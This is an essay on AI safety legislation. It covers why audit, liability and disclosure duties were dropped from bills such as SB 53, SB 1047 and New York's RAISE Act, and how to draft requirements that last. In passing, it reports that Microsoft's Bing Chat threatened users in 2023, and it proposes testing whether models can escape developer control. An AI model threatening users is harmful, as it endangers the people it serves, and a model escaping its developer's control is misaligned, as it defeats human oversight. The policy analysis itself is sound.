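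The law also has no enforcement clause of its own and names no agency to check what companies publish. Shen and colleagues expect the attorney general to rely on California's general law against unfair competition, which carries penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. SB 53's maximum is 400 times as high. A private citizen could sue only after losing money because of the missing disclosure, and could not collect penalties. Full disclosure might help copyright owners sue the developer, so a company could rationally decide that disclosing little is safer.

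The law took effect in 2026. Of the three large developers that Shen and colleagues examined, Anthropic published the most detailed account, and OpenAI published a short, general one. Google's brief statement covers all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, and says that its datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright".

A novelist who wants to know whether Google trained a model on her book can learn from the statement only that it is possible. To find out, she would need a way to submit the book's text and learn whether it was in the training data, and Shen and colleagues say no current policy requires that kind of access. She could not have found out from a more detailed summary either, so the committee's change of wording is only part of the problem.

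Food labels, which advocates of AI transparency often cite as a model, suggest that disclosures can be unreliable when nobody checks them. Shen and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples in 1994 and found that 48 per cent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped this sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Training data are harder to check than vitamin content, because an outsider usually cannot tell from a finished model what it was trained on.

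AB 2013 is weak, but xAI still sued to block it on constitutional grounds, arguing that it compelled speech and forced the company to give up trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026)). The case then went to the Ninth Circuit appeals court. In July the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief there defending the public's need for information about AI training data (Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026)).

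## Why these obligations were dropped

Six factors could explain why most of these obligations were dropped: costs that fall on a few well-organised firms, open-ended legal exposure, vague drafting, governors who can demand changes, pressure from other governments, and a lack of public attention. These factors overlap. For example, a company that fears lawsuits may complain to a governor about vague wording. None of them explains every important case.

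### Costs that fall on a few firms

Suppose a yearly audit would cost each of eight developers $2 million and would reduce risks to a state's 20 million residents by an amount worth $40 million. The benefit exceeds the total cost of $16 million, but each resident gains only $2, too little to justify writing to a senator. Each developer could rationally spend almost $2 million a year opposing the audit. Political scientists have long used this imbalance to explain how small industries prevail over a much larger public.

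*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites figures showing that industry hired 85 per cent of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023, when the total number of AI lobbyists grew by 120 per cent. In Brussels, 77 per cent of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission members held that year were with industry. These figures measure access and do not link any meeting to the deletion of a clause.

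SB 53 fits this explanation. Its heaviest duties fell on a few large developers, and it lost its audit and most of its maximum fine. The Illinois bill doesn't fit, because its audit requirement falls on the same few companies and no House member voted against the bill. Concentrating the cost may even have helped the bill, since the $500 million revenue threshold left most technology companies with no audit to pay for. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may also want to make their existing practices law so that competitors must meet the same standard. Anthropic made a similar argument for SB 53.

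New York's notice bill, by contrast, spread small costs across a huge number of businesses, each of which had to give only a one-line warning. Banks, film studios and chatbot companies all lobbied against it. Most of those industries already had trade associations, so they did not need to organise from scratch to oppose it.

### Open-ended lawsuits

A company can budget for a fine with a fixed maximum, but it cannot predict how many people will sue or what a court will award them. Sponsors clearly expected companies to have a strong fear of this uncertainty, and they usually left the right to sue out of their bills from the start, as Senator Wiener did in SB 53. It therefore rarely appears among the deleted provisions.

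Colorado's 2024 act and Virginia's HB 2094 both ruled out private lawsuits and left enforcement to the state attorney general. Colorado's legislators still repealed most of their act's duties, and Virginia's governor vetoed HB 2094.

Fear of lawsuits is an even weaker explanation in the EU, which kept strict liability for manufacturers but abandoned the milder AI Liability Directive. Manufacturers were used to strict liability, whereas the abandoned proposal would have created new presumptions against employers, lenders and anyone else who used AI carelessly. Companies and governments may resist an unfamiliar form of liability more than a stricter one they already know.

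### Vague duties

The release ban in New York's RAISE Act best supports this explanation, because it carried a $10 million fine for misjudging an "unreasonable" risk, which the text never defined. Canada's AIDA also supports it, since companies could not tell from the original bill whether it covered them.

But legislators also dropped some precise duties. SB 53's audit had a start date, a frequency and a defined task. Colorado's act listed what an impact assessment had to contain.

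Companies also welcome some kinds of vagueness. Business groups thanked Wiener for reducing the detail that SB 53 required in safety frameworks. When opponents of AB 2013, California's law on training data, complained of vague terms, a committee made the main disclosure duty even vaguer. People who complain about vagueness are often objecting to a court deciding what the words mean. Under a reasonable care standard, a court decides after the event whether the company took enough care. Under a loosely worded disclosure duty, the company first decides how much to publish, and an official who disagrees has to show that it published too little.

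### Governors and other executives

The governor's veto power lets a bill's opponents focus on one person, as SB 1047's opponents did with Governor Newsom. Governor Hochul in New York and Governor Lamont in Connecticut got what they wanted by threatening vetoes.

Executive power is greatest where no legislature is involved. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 federal memorandum that required US agencies to tell people when AI was used on them, let them opt out, and offer human review and appeal. In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced it with one that kept appeals, human oversight and the agencies' inventories of their AI systems, but removed notice and opt-out. The removal is also hard to explain by the cost to a few firms, because the duties fell on government agencies.

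A veto lets governors act on their objections to a bill, but it does not explain why they object. Governor Pritzker of Illinois also had a veto, yet he signed an audit requirement into law. Newsom vetoed an audit and a shutdown duty in 2024, then asked for proposals on both in 2026. Veto power also does not explain why New York's legislators cut the audit and whistleblower provisions from the RAISE Act before Hochul received it.

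The drafts may still understate governors' influence, because legislators often cut back a bill to avoid a veto. For example, Newsom's office took part in the talks on SB 53's amendments.

### Pressure from Washington and from rivals abroad

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version made this moratorium a condition of receiving certain federal broadband money. On 1 July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

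A provision that removes duties can be as politically fragile as one that imposes them. The moratorium shared several weaknesses with fragile safety obligations. It was broad enough to threaten popular laws on children's safety and deepfakes, and it burdened state officials, a small, well-organised group. Republican governors and attorneys general were among those who objected, so it was difficult for Republican senators to treat the vote as a matter of party loyalty.

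*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans were promoting similar language again by November. On 11 December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, because preemption requires a federal statute, the Constitution or a regulation that Congress has authorised. The order instead made state AI laws more costly to keep. It withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws and created a Justice Department task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging such laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

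| Date | Federal measure | Intended effect on state AI laws | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium | Stop states from enforcing most of them | Removed by the Senate |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Challenge them in court and withhold broadband money | Signed |
| March 2026 | White House legislative framework | Replace them with a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Recommendation to Congress |
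| June 2026 | Great American AI Act | Freeze laws on AI development for three years | Draft |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission policy statement | Treat some as preempted where they conflict with federal rules | Proposed |
| November 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act | Displace weaker laws and keep stronger ones | Not enacted |

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the draft Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development and, in exchange, required audits of the leading developers twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release. A safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about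 the dangers of advanced AI.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, instead proposed a statement that describes a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. No court had settled the question when Colorado's legislators replaced their act.

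Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. All three are among the main duties in the Illinois law. On 19 November Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force.

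It can be hard to tell which of two laws is more protective. Suppose a federal law gave developers 15 days to report any theft of a model's weights, and a state law gave them 72 hours but counted a theft only if someone was hurt. The state law would have a stricter deadline but a weaker definition of theft. Broadband Breakfast includes the question of who would make that judgement in its list of unanswered questions. For now, states can still regulate because Congress has not passed a preemption statute. Democrats' control of the House from January makes a bill that protects stronger state laws more likely.

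The strongest evidence that federal pressure works comes from Virginia, where legislators shelved AI bills in 2026 partly because they feared losing the broadband money. But Connecticut and Illinois passed new laws under the same order, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026) found in June that states were increasingly regulating AI. Federal pressure also came too late to explain why SB 1047 was vetoed or why the Texas bill was rewritten in March 2025.

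An older argument appeals to fear of a foreign rival. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the belief that a country becomes safer by dismantling safety rules so that it can dominate AI "Regulation Sacrifice". He thinks a race without safeguards makes the competitors less secure. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues said companies regularly tell American policymakers that regulation would make the country lose an "AI arms race" with China.

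This argument may make legislators reluctant to regulate, but it is a poor predictor of which duties they will drop. Competition with China did not ease between September 2025, when California removed its audit requirement, and May 2026, when Illinois passed one. In Europe, most member states had objected to the AI Liability Directive before the US criticism at the Paris summit.

### Public attention and the GPS-Bench test

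Legislators may protect a duty if voters care about the harm it addresses. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *GPS-BENCH*, a benchmark for computer simulations of AI policy. They scored eleven real measures from 0 to 1 for public salience (how much people worry about the problem) and rated the cost to industry as low, medium or high. The salience scores draw on polls by the Pew Research Center and the AI Policy Institute, in which 66 to 87 per cent of people worried about deepfakes, 56 per cent about jobs and 55 per cent about bias.

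| Public salience | Cost to industry | Measures | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 or higher | Low or medium | 3 | 3 |
| 0.6 or higher | High | 0 | None to count |
| Below 0.6 | Low or medium | 3 | 2 |
| Below 0.6 | High | 5 | 1 |

The three popular, inexpensive measures dealt with election deepfakes, AI voices in robocalls, and AI-generated images of people who had not consented. Four of the five costly measures that drew little public attention failed, including a comprehensive federal AI law and an outright ban on facial recognition. The fifth, binding transparency rules for general-purpose AI (apparently the EU's), succeeded, and Le and colleagues attribute this to a strong regulatory culture.

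If chance alone had decided which four of these eight measures succeeded, a split this lopsided would occur once in 14 tries. That is suggestive, but the sample cannot separate the effects of attention and cost because it contains no measure that was both popular and expensive. The authors also rated the costs by hand, and someone who knows that a bill failed may remember it as expensive. One of the failed measures is listed as "frontier-model license + liability". This is apparently SB 1047, although that bill did not require a licence.

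The test also counts a measure as a success if it passed, even if its duties did not last. One such success is an anti-discrimination law that appears to be Colorado's 2024 act. SB 53, which passed after losing its audit requirement, would also count.

In a separate exercise, Le and colleagues used language models to play politicians, voters, companies and security agencies, and to estimate how likely a measure was to pass. A licensing requirement for training frontier models had an estimated 8 per cent chance in ordinary conditions and 82 per cent after an attack on a power grid. The estimate for a lighter duty to report large training runs rose from 18 to 82 per cent. The return of audits and shutdown duties after the incidents of 2026 fits this pattern. But the estimates may only reflect the familiar idea that disasters produce regulation, and Le and colleagues say the numbers are not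 empirical predictions.

The same method gave the right result for 37 of 48 real decisions from 2023 to 2025, including the failure of the ten-year moratorium. It was right in 95 per cent of the clear cases but 66 per cent of the hard ones. One of its errors was to give the law that resembles Colorado's a 35 per cent chance of passing.

Outside the test, public attention explains some contrasts well. The EU banned sexual deepfakes while it postponed its high-risk duties, and Hochul signed a ban on AI toys days after announcing her veto of the notice bill. SB 53's narrower definition of weight theft was a technical change that few voters would have noticed.

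Two bills do not fit this explanation well. SB 1047 received more publicity than any other state AI bill and still failed, perhaps because people who had heard of it did not necessarily worry about the disasters it addressed. Virginia's House shelved a bill on children's use of chatbots, even though many parents worry about the subject.

### Industry capture or better drafting

Supporters of the dropped obligations often blame regulatory capture, which Wei and colleagues define as an outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. Under this definition, it is not capture when a company persuades legislators to fix a real mistake, or when legislators pass a bad law without industry influence.

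Researchers interviewed experts in 17 sessions in January and February 2024, before the fights over most of these bills. In 15 sessions, experts said that companies influenced policy by setting the agenda, for example by deciding which risks officials discussed. In 13, they mentioned direct lobbying. Most experts feared that regulatory capture would produce weak rules or none, though most did not think it had already happened in the United States. The experts also named 14 goals for AI regulation, so it is hard to show that any particular outcome is against the public interest.

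Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies also influence lawmakers in a less obvious way, by using their own safety tests and voluntary policies to steer them towards self-governance. They do not claim that the companies' safety methods are ineffective. Their argument fits SB 53, which lets each developer write its own framework and then requires the developer to follow it. In its response to SB 1047, Anthropic called the immaturity of AI evaluations "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". The AI Alliance, a coalition whose members include Meta and IBM, wanted exceptions for open-source models throughout that bill.

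Other researchers make the accusation more broadly. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, uses news coverage of major AI events to map industry interference. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* counts 27 patterns in their results. News reports can document attempts to influence a law, but they seldom show that an attempt changed the text. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* notes that much of the industry fought SB 1047 even though the bill covered only a narrow class of advanced models.

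Critics of the bills reply that their objections were sound. Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, written while SB 1047 awaited a decision, argues that an agency created to prevent disasters would gradually start regulating ordinary uses of AI under pressure from interest groups and politicians. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies all have reasons to want a regulator that protects them from AI. On this view, deleting the Frontier Model Division from the bill removed an agency that such groups could later have captured. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that hasty lawmakers are also easily captured, because they depend on the dominant companies for expertise.

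Some industry objections improved the drafting. The California Chamber of Commerce's complaints led legislators to remove a confusing exemption from SB 1047 and narrow the bill's shutdown duty.

Comparing each change with the reason given for it can help tell the two accounts apart. If the problem was a vague term, lawmakers could fix it by defining the term. California did something like this when it listed the factors for judging reasonable care, whereas New York deleted its release ban without trying a definition. It also matters whether people with nothing to gain raised the same objection. Dated drafts, meeting records and companies' internal cost estimates would show who asked for what, and whether companies privately thought they could manage burdens they publicly called unworkable. If auditors in Illinois do their work from 2028 at a modest cost, the claim that California's audit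 was premature will also look weaker.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule can match one group's wishes without that group having captured the regulator, so similar wording alone does not prove capture. The paper analysed 2,664 comments sent to US federal agencies about AI and found that, for comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This counts against the theory that companies overwhelm officials with technical material in public comments. It offers little evidence about private meetings, or about state legislatures, where most of the duties were dropped.

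On the available evidence, SB 1047's narrower shutdown duty looks like a repair to the drafting, while the removal of SB 53's audit requirement looks more like a concession. The analysis that listed the deletion gave no reason for it, and the 2030 start date had already given the young auditing industry time to develop. The hardest change to defend as better drafting is the one that made the theft of a model's weights an incident only if someone died or was injured. Under the earlier, simpler wording, a developer that discovered a theft would have known at once that it had to report it.

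## How to write safety requirements that last

The sponsor of an AI bill has little control over lobbying or federal threats, but can choose how a duty is worded, which companies it covers and when it starts. Political scientists have studied how such choices affect whether a law survives. Their evidence applies only loosely to AI bills. Most of it comes from American federal laws on welfare, taxes and finance, and it covers the years after a law passes, whereas legislators cut many AI duties before passage.

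### What makes a law endure

Patashnik argues in *Reforms at Risk* that lasting reforms break up the network of officials and interest groups behind the old policy. For example, when Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also abolished the board that had shielded them from competition. Airlines then adapted, merged or went out of business, so few companies had reason to want the old rules back. After the 1986 tax reform, by contrast, Congress kept its usual procedure for passing tax bills, and lobbyists won new loopholes, according to Patashnik and Zelizer in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*.

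A law can also create its own supporters, an effect called policy feedback. Social Security, the American public pension, was slow to do this. Workers began paying its tax in 1937, but the original law delayed monthly pensions until 1942. Congress brought the first payments forward to 1940 and made them more generous, and retirees eventually became the country's most politically active age group.

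AI safety duties are poorly suited to winning supporters in this way. When they work, they prevent a disaster, and nobody knows whom it would have hurt. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, Patashnik said it is much harder to build a coalition around rules that slightly reduce the spread of disease than around a pension. He named two warning signs that a law may not survive: benefits spread thinly across the public, and large, early losses for a particular group. Most duties on frontier developers show both. Patashnik and Weaver (2020) offer policy analysts a checklist of such signs in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*.

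Some laws, including the Clean Air Act, last even though their benefits are spread thinly across many people. Patashnik and Zelizer find that such laws usually last because they changed which institutions hold power or created business for companies that then defend the law. An audit requirement would create business for auditors, whereas a duty to publish a safety framework creates little business for anyone.

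Laws are most vulnerable in their early years. In *Repeal Proofing the Biden Administration* (Washington Monthly, 2020), Patashnik reviews a study of 111 notable repeals by Congress between 1877 and 2012, which found that the risk of repeal rose for about ten years after a law passed, then fell sharply. Another study he cites found that in each of its first ten years, a federal spending programme has a 1 per cent chance of ending and a 4 to 5 per cent chance of either ending or changing. At those rates, about a tenth of programmes end within a decade, and more than a third end or change. Programmes are therefore changed more often than they are ended, and the same has been true of AI duties.

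Laws passed with votes from both parties are also less likely to face repeal than laws passed with the same number of votes from one party. Illinois's audit requirement, which no House member opposed, starts with that advantage. But in 1988 Congress voted overwhelmingly to add drug coverage to Medicare, the health programme for older people, and repealed the law about a year later. Opponents had falsely told retirees that they would all pay the maximum premium of $800.

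### Wording, coverage and regulators

Requiring a specific act lets companies estimate the cost in advance and avoids the complaint that the requirement is vague, but Colorado's detailed impact assessments were still dropped.

Leaving the details to regulators may only move the dispute from the legislature to the agencies. Dodd-Frank, the law Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, set a framework and left agencies to fill it in. In early 2011, 488 companies and other groups reported lobbying on it. By September 2013, regulators had missed 61 per cent of the 280 deadlines for new rules that had passed.

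*Law Proofing the Future* argues, to the contrary, that general principles, such as compensation for harm, have outlasted many technologies, while rules written for one technology become outdated and agencies struggle to revise them. Both arguments can be right, because the principles the paper defends come largely from court decisions and did not have to pass a committee vote, whereas a new general duty in an AI bill does. Specific requirements, however, cover only the dangers that drafters have thought of. For example, a law that requires tests for help with biological weapons does not address a model that hacks other companies.

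A duty that applies only to the largest firms has fewer opponents, and those firms may disagree with one another. Patashnik recommends designing laws to divide opponents. His example is a limit on methane leaks, which some oil and gas companies might support because it would hurt competitors with higher emissions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for the Illinois bill suggests that an audit requirement can divide AI companies too.

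The drawback is that the law misses dangerous models from small firms. Bommasani and colleagues recommend letting officials change both the number in a threshold and what it measures, such as revenue or computing power. That would help keep the law current, but companies just below the threshold would be less certain of staying exempt, and so more likely to oppose the bill.

Assigning enforcement to an existing agency avoids creating a new bureaucracy that critics can attack, as they could with SB 1047's proposed Frontier Model Division. But an existing agency already has other priorities and constituents. Dodd-Frank gave much of its work to existing regulators, two of which fought over jurisdiction. Congressman Barney Frank had wanted to merge them, but allies of the farm lobby wanted to keep the one that oversaw agricultural trading. Republicans in Congress then refused to increase the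 agencies' budgets significantly, which weakened enforcement without a public vote on the law.

The same law created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which gets its money directly from the Federal Reserve, so opponents could not cut its funding in the same way. New York's AI office combines the two approaches, since it is part of an existing department and developers pay for it. This looks like the better model, though companies that fund a regulator have a reason to fight over its size.

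Copying another state's law makes it harder for companies to argue that a duty is unworkable. Bommasani and colleagues call harmonisation "critical to reducing compliance burdens". But the state also copies the original's omissions, as New York did with California's narrow definition of weight theft. And if a court ruled that one state's disclosure duty violated the First Amendment, companies could cite that ruling to challenge the same wording in other states.

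Sponsors can limit the drawbacks of harmonisation by copying another law's structure and definitions but keeping stricter terms of their own, as Illinois did. *The California Privacy Rights Act of 2020*, which voters passed as Proposition 24, favours compatibility with other jurisdictions' laws only "to the extent it advances consumer privacy and business compliance".

### When duties start

EU legislators could justify postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties because the technical standards were late. Finishing the standards before the duties take effect would remove that justification. But if a law cannot take effect without standards, the people who write them control the start date, and a company with experts on the committee could benefit from delay.

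Legislators could instead write a simple procedure into the law, to apply until the standard is ready. It would probably be cruder than one engineers had agreed on, and companies might have to change their systems twice, but they would have a weaker case for delay.

**Phasing in.** A later start gives companies time to prepare and gives legislators an easy concession to offer. Illinois kept its audit requirement partly by moving the deadline from 2027 to 2028. But research on policy feedback counts against long delays. Medicare was running within a year of its passage, while many core provisions of the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, did not start for four years. Patashnik blames the delay for some of the law's early trouble.

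Colorado's legislators postponed an act and then repealed it before it took effect, and Illinois has left almost 18 months between signature and the first audits. Before a duty is enforced, it has no record of success, and companies have spent little on complying with it. Patashnik finds that laws are harder to reverse once companies have made investments that depend on them. A developer that has hired compliance staff and reorganised its test records would gain less from a repeal, and might want its competitors to bear the same cost.

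Phasing in requirements therefore works best if some duties start early. A law could require developers to choose an auditor and start keeping the necessary records within six months, even if the first full audit is two years away.

A bill can set its strictest duties to take effect only after a trigger, such as a serious incident or a test showing that a model has a dangerous capability. Legislators who doubt the danger is real can vote for duties they do not expect to apply. If the trigger occurs, the duties start without a new bill.

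A duty that hasn't been triggered can attract as much opposition as an active one, while doing nothing to win supporters. The Affordable Care Act, for example, created a board to recommend cuts to Medicare's costs only if spending per person was set to grow faster than specified rates. Spending growth slowed, so the government had not convened the board by 2013. Critics were already calling it a "rationing board", and Congress later repealed it.

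An incident trigger also means that somebody may have to get hurt first. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings before the disastrous tenth. A capability trigger could apply sooner, but a developer that runs its own test has a reason not to test thoroughly. Either kind of trigger should count near misses, and someone other than the developer should be able to declare that it has been met.

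### Protection from courts and legislators

A severability clause keeps the rest of a law in force if a court strikes down one part. Such clauses are common and easy to add, but they don't stop legislators from removing a duty. The surviving law may also be much weaker. The Supreme Court upheld the Affordable Care Act's insurance mandate but let states refuse to expand Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, without losing their existing funding. By September 2013, 22 states had announced that they would refuse.

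Drafters also have to make the duties work separately. Suppose a law requires a developer to publish a safety framework and an auditor to check whether the developer followed it. If a court struck down the whole framework section as compelled speech, the severability clause would preserve the audit requirement, but the auditor would have no required framework to check against. Putting the duty to write the framework and the duty to publish it in separate sections of the law would avoid this.

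Ballot measures offer stronger protection from legislators. In 2018 more than 629,000 Californians signed petitions for a privacy measure, and the legislature responded by passing its own privacy law. In 2019, before that law took effect, legislators considered bills that would have "significantly weakened it", according to the findings in Proposition 24. The law's supporters put Proposition 24 on the ballot, and voters approved it in November 2020.

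California's constitution prevents legislators from changing a law that voters proposed and passed, unless voters approve the change or the law itself allows it. Proposition 24 allows amendments consistent with its purpose of protecting privacy, according to Californians for Consumer Privacy's *Yes, Prop 24 Can Be Amended to Further Enhance Privacy*. SPUR's *CA Prop 24 Consumer Data Privacy* reports that these amendments need only a simple majority, and that the measure gave a new privacy agency $10 million a year. The California Globe notes that any change to the law's main exemptions must enhance privacy. Legislators can therefore strengthen the law more easily than they can weaken it.

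Only about one in 15 California ballot initiatives passes. *AI’s New Test on California’s Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025) reports that 19 per cent of the 2,152 initiatives submitted by late 2025 reached the ballot, and 35 per cent of those passed. Voters who are unsure usually vote no, and many may be unsure about a subject as obscure as audits of frontier developers. Opponents can also spend heavily. In a study of 448 state measures, those on health care did well but were especially sensitive to opposition spending, according to WashU's *Health-related ballot measures more likely to pass*.

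Supporters of AI regulation have already turned to the ballot after a veto. A week after Governor Newsom vetoed a bill on children's chatbots in 2025, supporters led by the advocacy group Common Sense Media filed a ballot measure that reused much of the bill's language, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. OpenAI released a competing measure. In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their proposals into one, which Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written. The merged measure included independent audits of the risks to children, with reports to the attorney general, according to Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative*.

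Other child-safety advocates objected. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* quotes John Bennett of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, who warned that later changes would need a two-thirds vote of the legislature. "We can't just come back and change this in a year or two," he said. *Special Vote Thresholds for Amending Voter-Approved Ballot Measures* (Micheli, 2026) confirms that two-thirds is the most common requirement for such amendments. Bennett's group also thought the measure's focus on "severe harms" would leave out emotional distress. A company could use such a measure to make a weak rule hard to strengthen.

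Proposition 24's approach to amendments partly answers Bennett, because a simple majority of the legislature can add protections. But legislators may have trouble removing a requirement they find useless or harmful, and courts may have to decide whether a change furthers the measure's purpose. A state ballot measure also can't stop Congress from overriding a duty.

Threatening a ballot measure may be more useful than passing one, because sponsors can withdraw it in return for a deal with legislators. In September 2026, two months before the election, Newsom signed a chatbot law with time limits for minors, mandatory safety plans and possible liability for companies that fail to act. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the law. This resembles what happened in 2018, but the law is named after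 a teenager who died by suicide, so public concern may have led legislators to pass it even without the threat of a ballot measure.

### Durable but weak

Most of these choices make a duty last longer by requiring less of companies. If taken too far, they produce a law that no one has reason to repeal because it changes nothing. Patashnik and Zelizer note that Congress often passes symbolic laws, which let members show support for a popular cause without imposing the burdens of real reform. Anthropic argued that SB 53 would formalise existing practice, which is a reason to expect both that the law will last and that its effect will be modest.

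Sponsors therefore have to weigh a duty's chance of survival against its effect. Suppose a bill that requires only disclosure has an 80 per cent chance of passing and would prevent $20 million of expected harm a year, for an expected benefit of $16 million. If adding an audit cuts the chance of passage to 40 per cent, the two duties together have to prevent $40 million a year to match that, so the audit must prevent at least another $20 million. The case for including the audit is stronger if legislators would delete it and pass the rest, as California's did with SB 53.

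Supporters of starting with disclosure reply that it makes stronger rules possible later, by producing evidence of danger and prompting people to act on it. Casper and colleagues partly agree. They argue that AI regulation should first aim to help people identify and study the risks, because demanding strong evidence before requiring any transparency makes that evidence harder to get. They quote members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 on the grounds that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. They also warn that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

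Illinois gives the reply some support, because advocates of the audit cited developers' own safety evaluations. But leading developers were publishing evaluations before any state required them, so disclosure laws may have contributed little to that evidence. California's proposals for audits and shutdown powers followed hacking incidents, some of which developers could not have disclosed for months because they had not noticed them.

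Developers also choose what to reveal. Casper and colleagues write that Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, and that Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. SB 53's incident rules probably would not have required such a report, since nobody was hurt. Disclosure produces useful evidence only if the law also covers near misses and lets someone check the developer's account.

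The claim that disclosure creates supporters is weaker. Researchers and journalists benefit from published frameworks, but few of them depend on those documents for a living. Auditors would earn their income from audits, so they would have more reason to defend the law. But they might also lobby for audits that are profitable and easy to pass.

Social Security and California's privacy law both started weak and became stronger. But Social Security paid pensions to millions of people, and strengthening the privacy law took a ballot measure, so neither shows that publishing safety documents by itself leads to stricter rules.

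### An audit requirement, drafted twice

Suppose a state senator wants outside audits of AI developers and introduces this clause in January 2027:

> Every developer of an advanced AI model must have an independent auditor examine it regularly to ensure that it poses no unreasonable risk. A new AI Safety Agency will set standards for these audits. This section takes effect immediately.

Almost every phrase gives opponents an argument. "Advanced" could include a start-up's model, "regularly" could mean every month, and no auditor can "ensure" that a model is safe. Companies would also have to comply before the agency had hired anyone to write the standards. A sturdier version might read:

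> From 1 January 2029, a developer that has over $500 million in yearly revenue and has trained a model using over 10^26 operations must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must report to the attorney general whether the developer carried out every test in its written safety framework. If the attorney general has not issued auditing standards by 1 July 2028, auditors must use the procedure in the appendix. Within 90 days of a serious incident or near miss, the auditor must also test the model involved. If a court strikes down one of these duties, the others remain in force.

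| Change | Objection it answers | Protection it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the developer's promises, not the model's safety | Auditors would make subjective judgments | A developer that promises little can pass |
| Covers only large developers | Start-ups cannot afford audits | A small firm's dangerous model gets no audit |
| Uses the attorney general | The state does not need a new agency | Specialist staff who could question an audit |
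| Starts in 2029 | Too few auditors exist | Two years of checks, with time for a repeal |
| Includes a fallback procedure | Standards may be late | Possibly a better method, if experts had more time |
| Tests a model only after an incident or near miss | The danger is hypothetical | Independent tests before anything goes wrong |
| Adds severability | One successful lawsuit could end every duty | Little, if each duty works alone |

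The first change sacrifices the most protection. Like the Illinois audit, the more durable version would miss a danger the developer had never promised to test for, such as help with attacking a power grid, until somebody noticed an incident or near miss.

The senator could recover much of this protection by requiring every large developer to test, before release, whether a model can help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, or escape the developer's control. The auditor would check that the developer had run these three tests and report the results. The duty would stay specific, but developers could no longer choose all their own tests. She could also require developers to hire an auditor by the end of 2027, so that they have contracts and records in place before the first full audit.

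The list would need updating, and the law could let the attorney general add tests but not remove them. This would borrow from Proposition 24, which favors changes that strengthen the law, although a later legislature could still repeal the whole section if it were an ordinary statute. Developers would object that they could not predict the cost of future tests. A limit of one new test a year would make the cost easier to predict, but if an incident revealed several new dangers, the attorney general would have to choose which to cover first.
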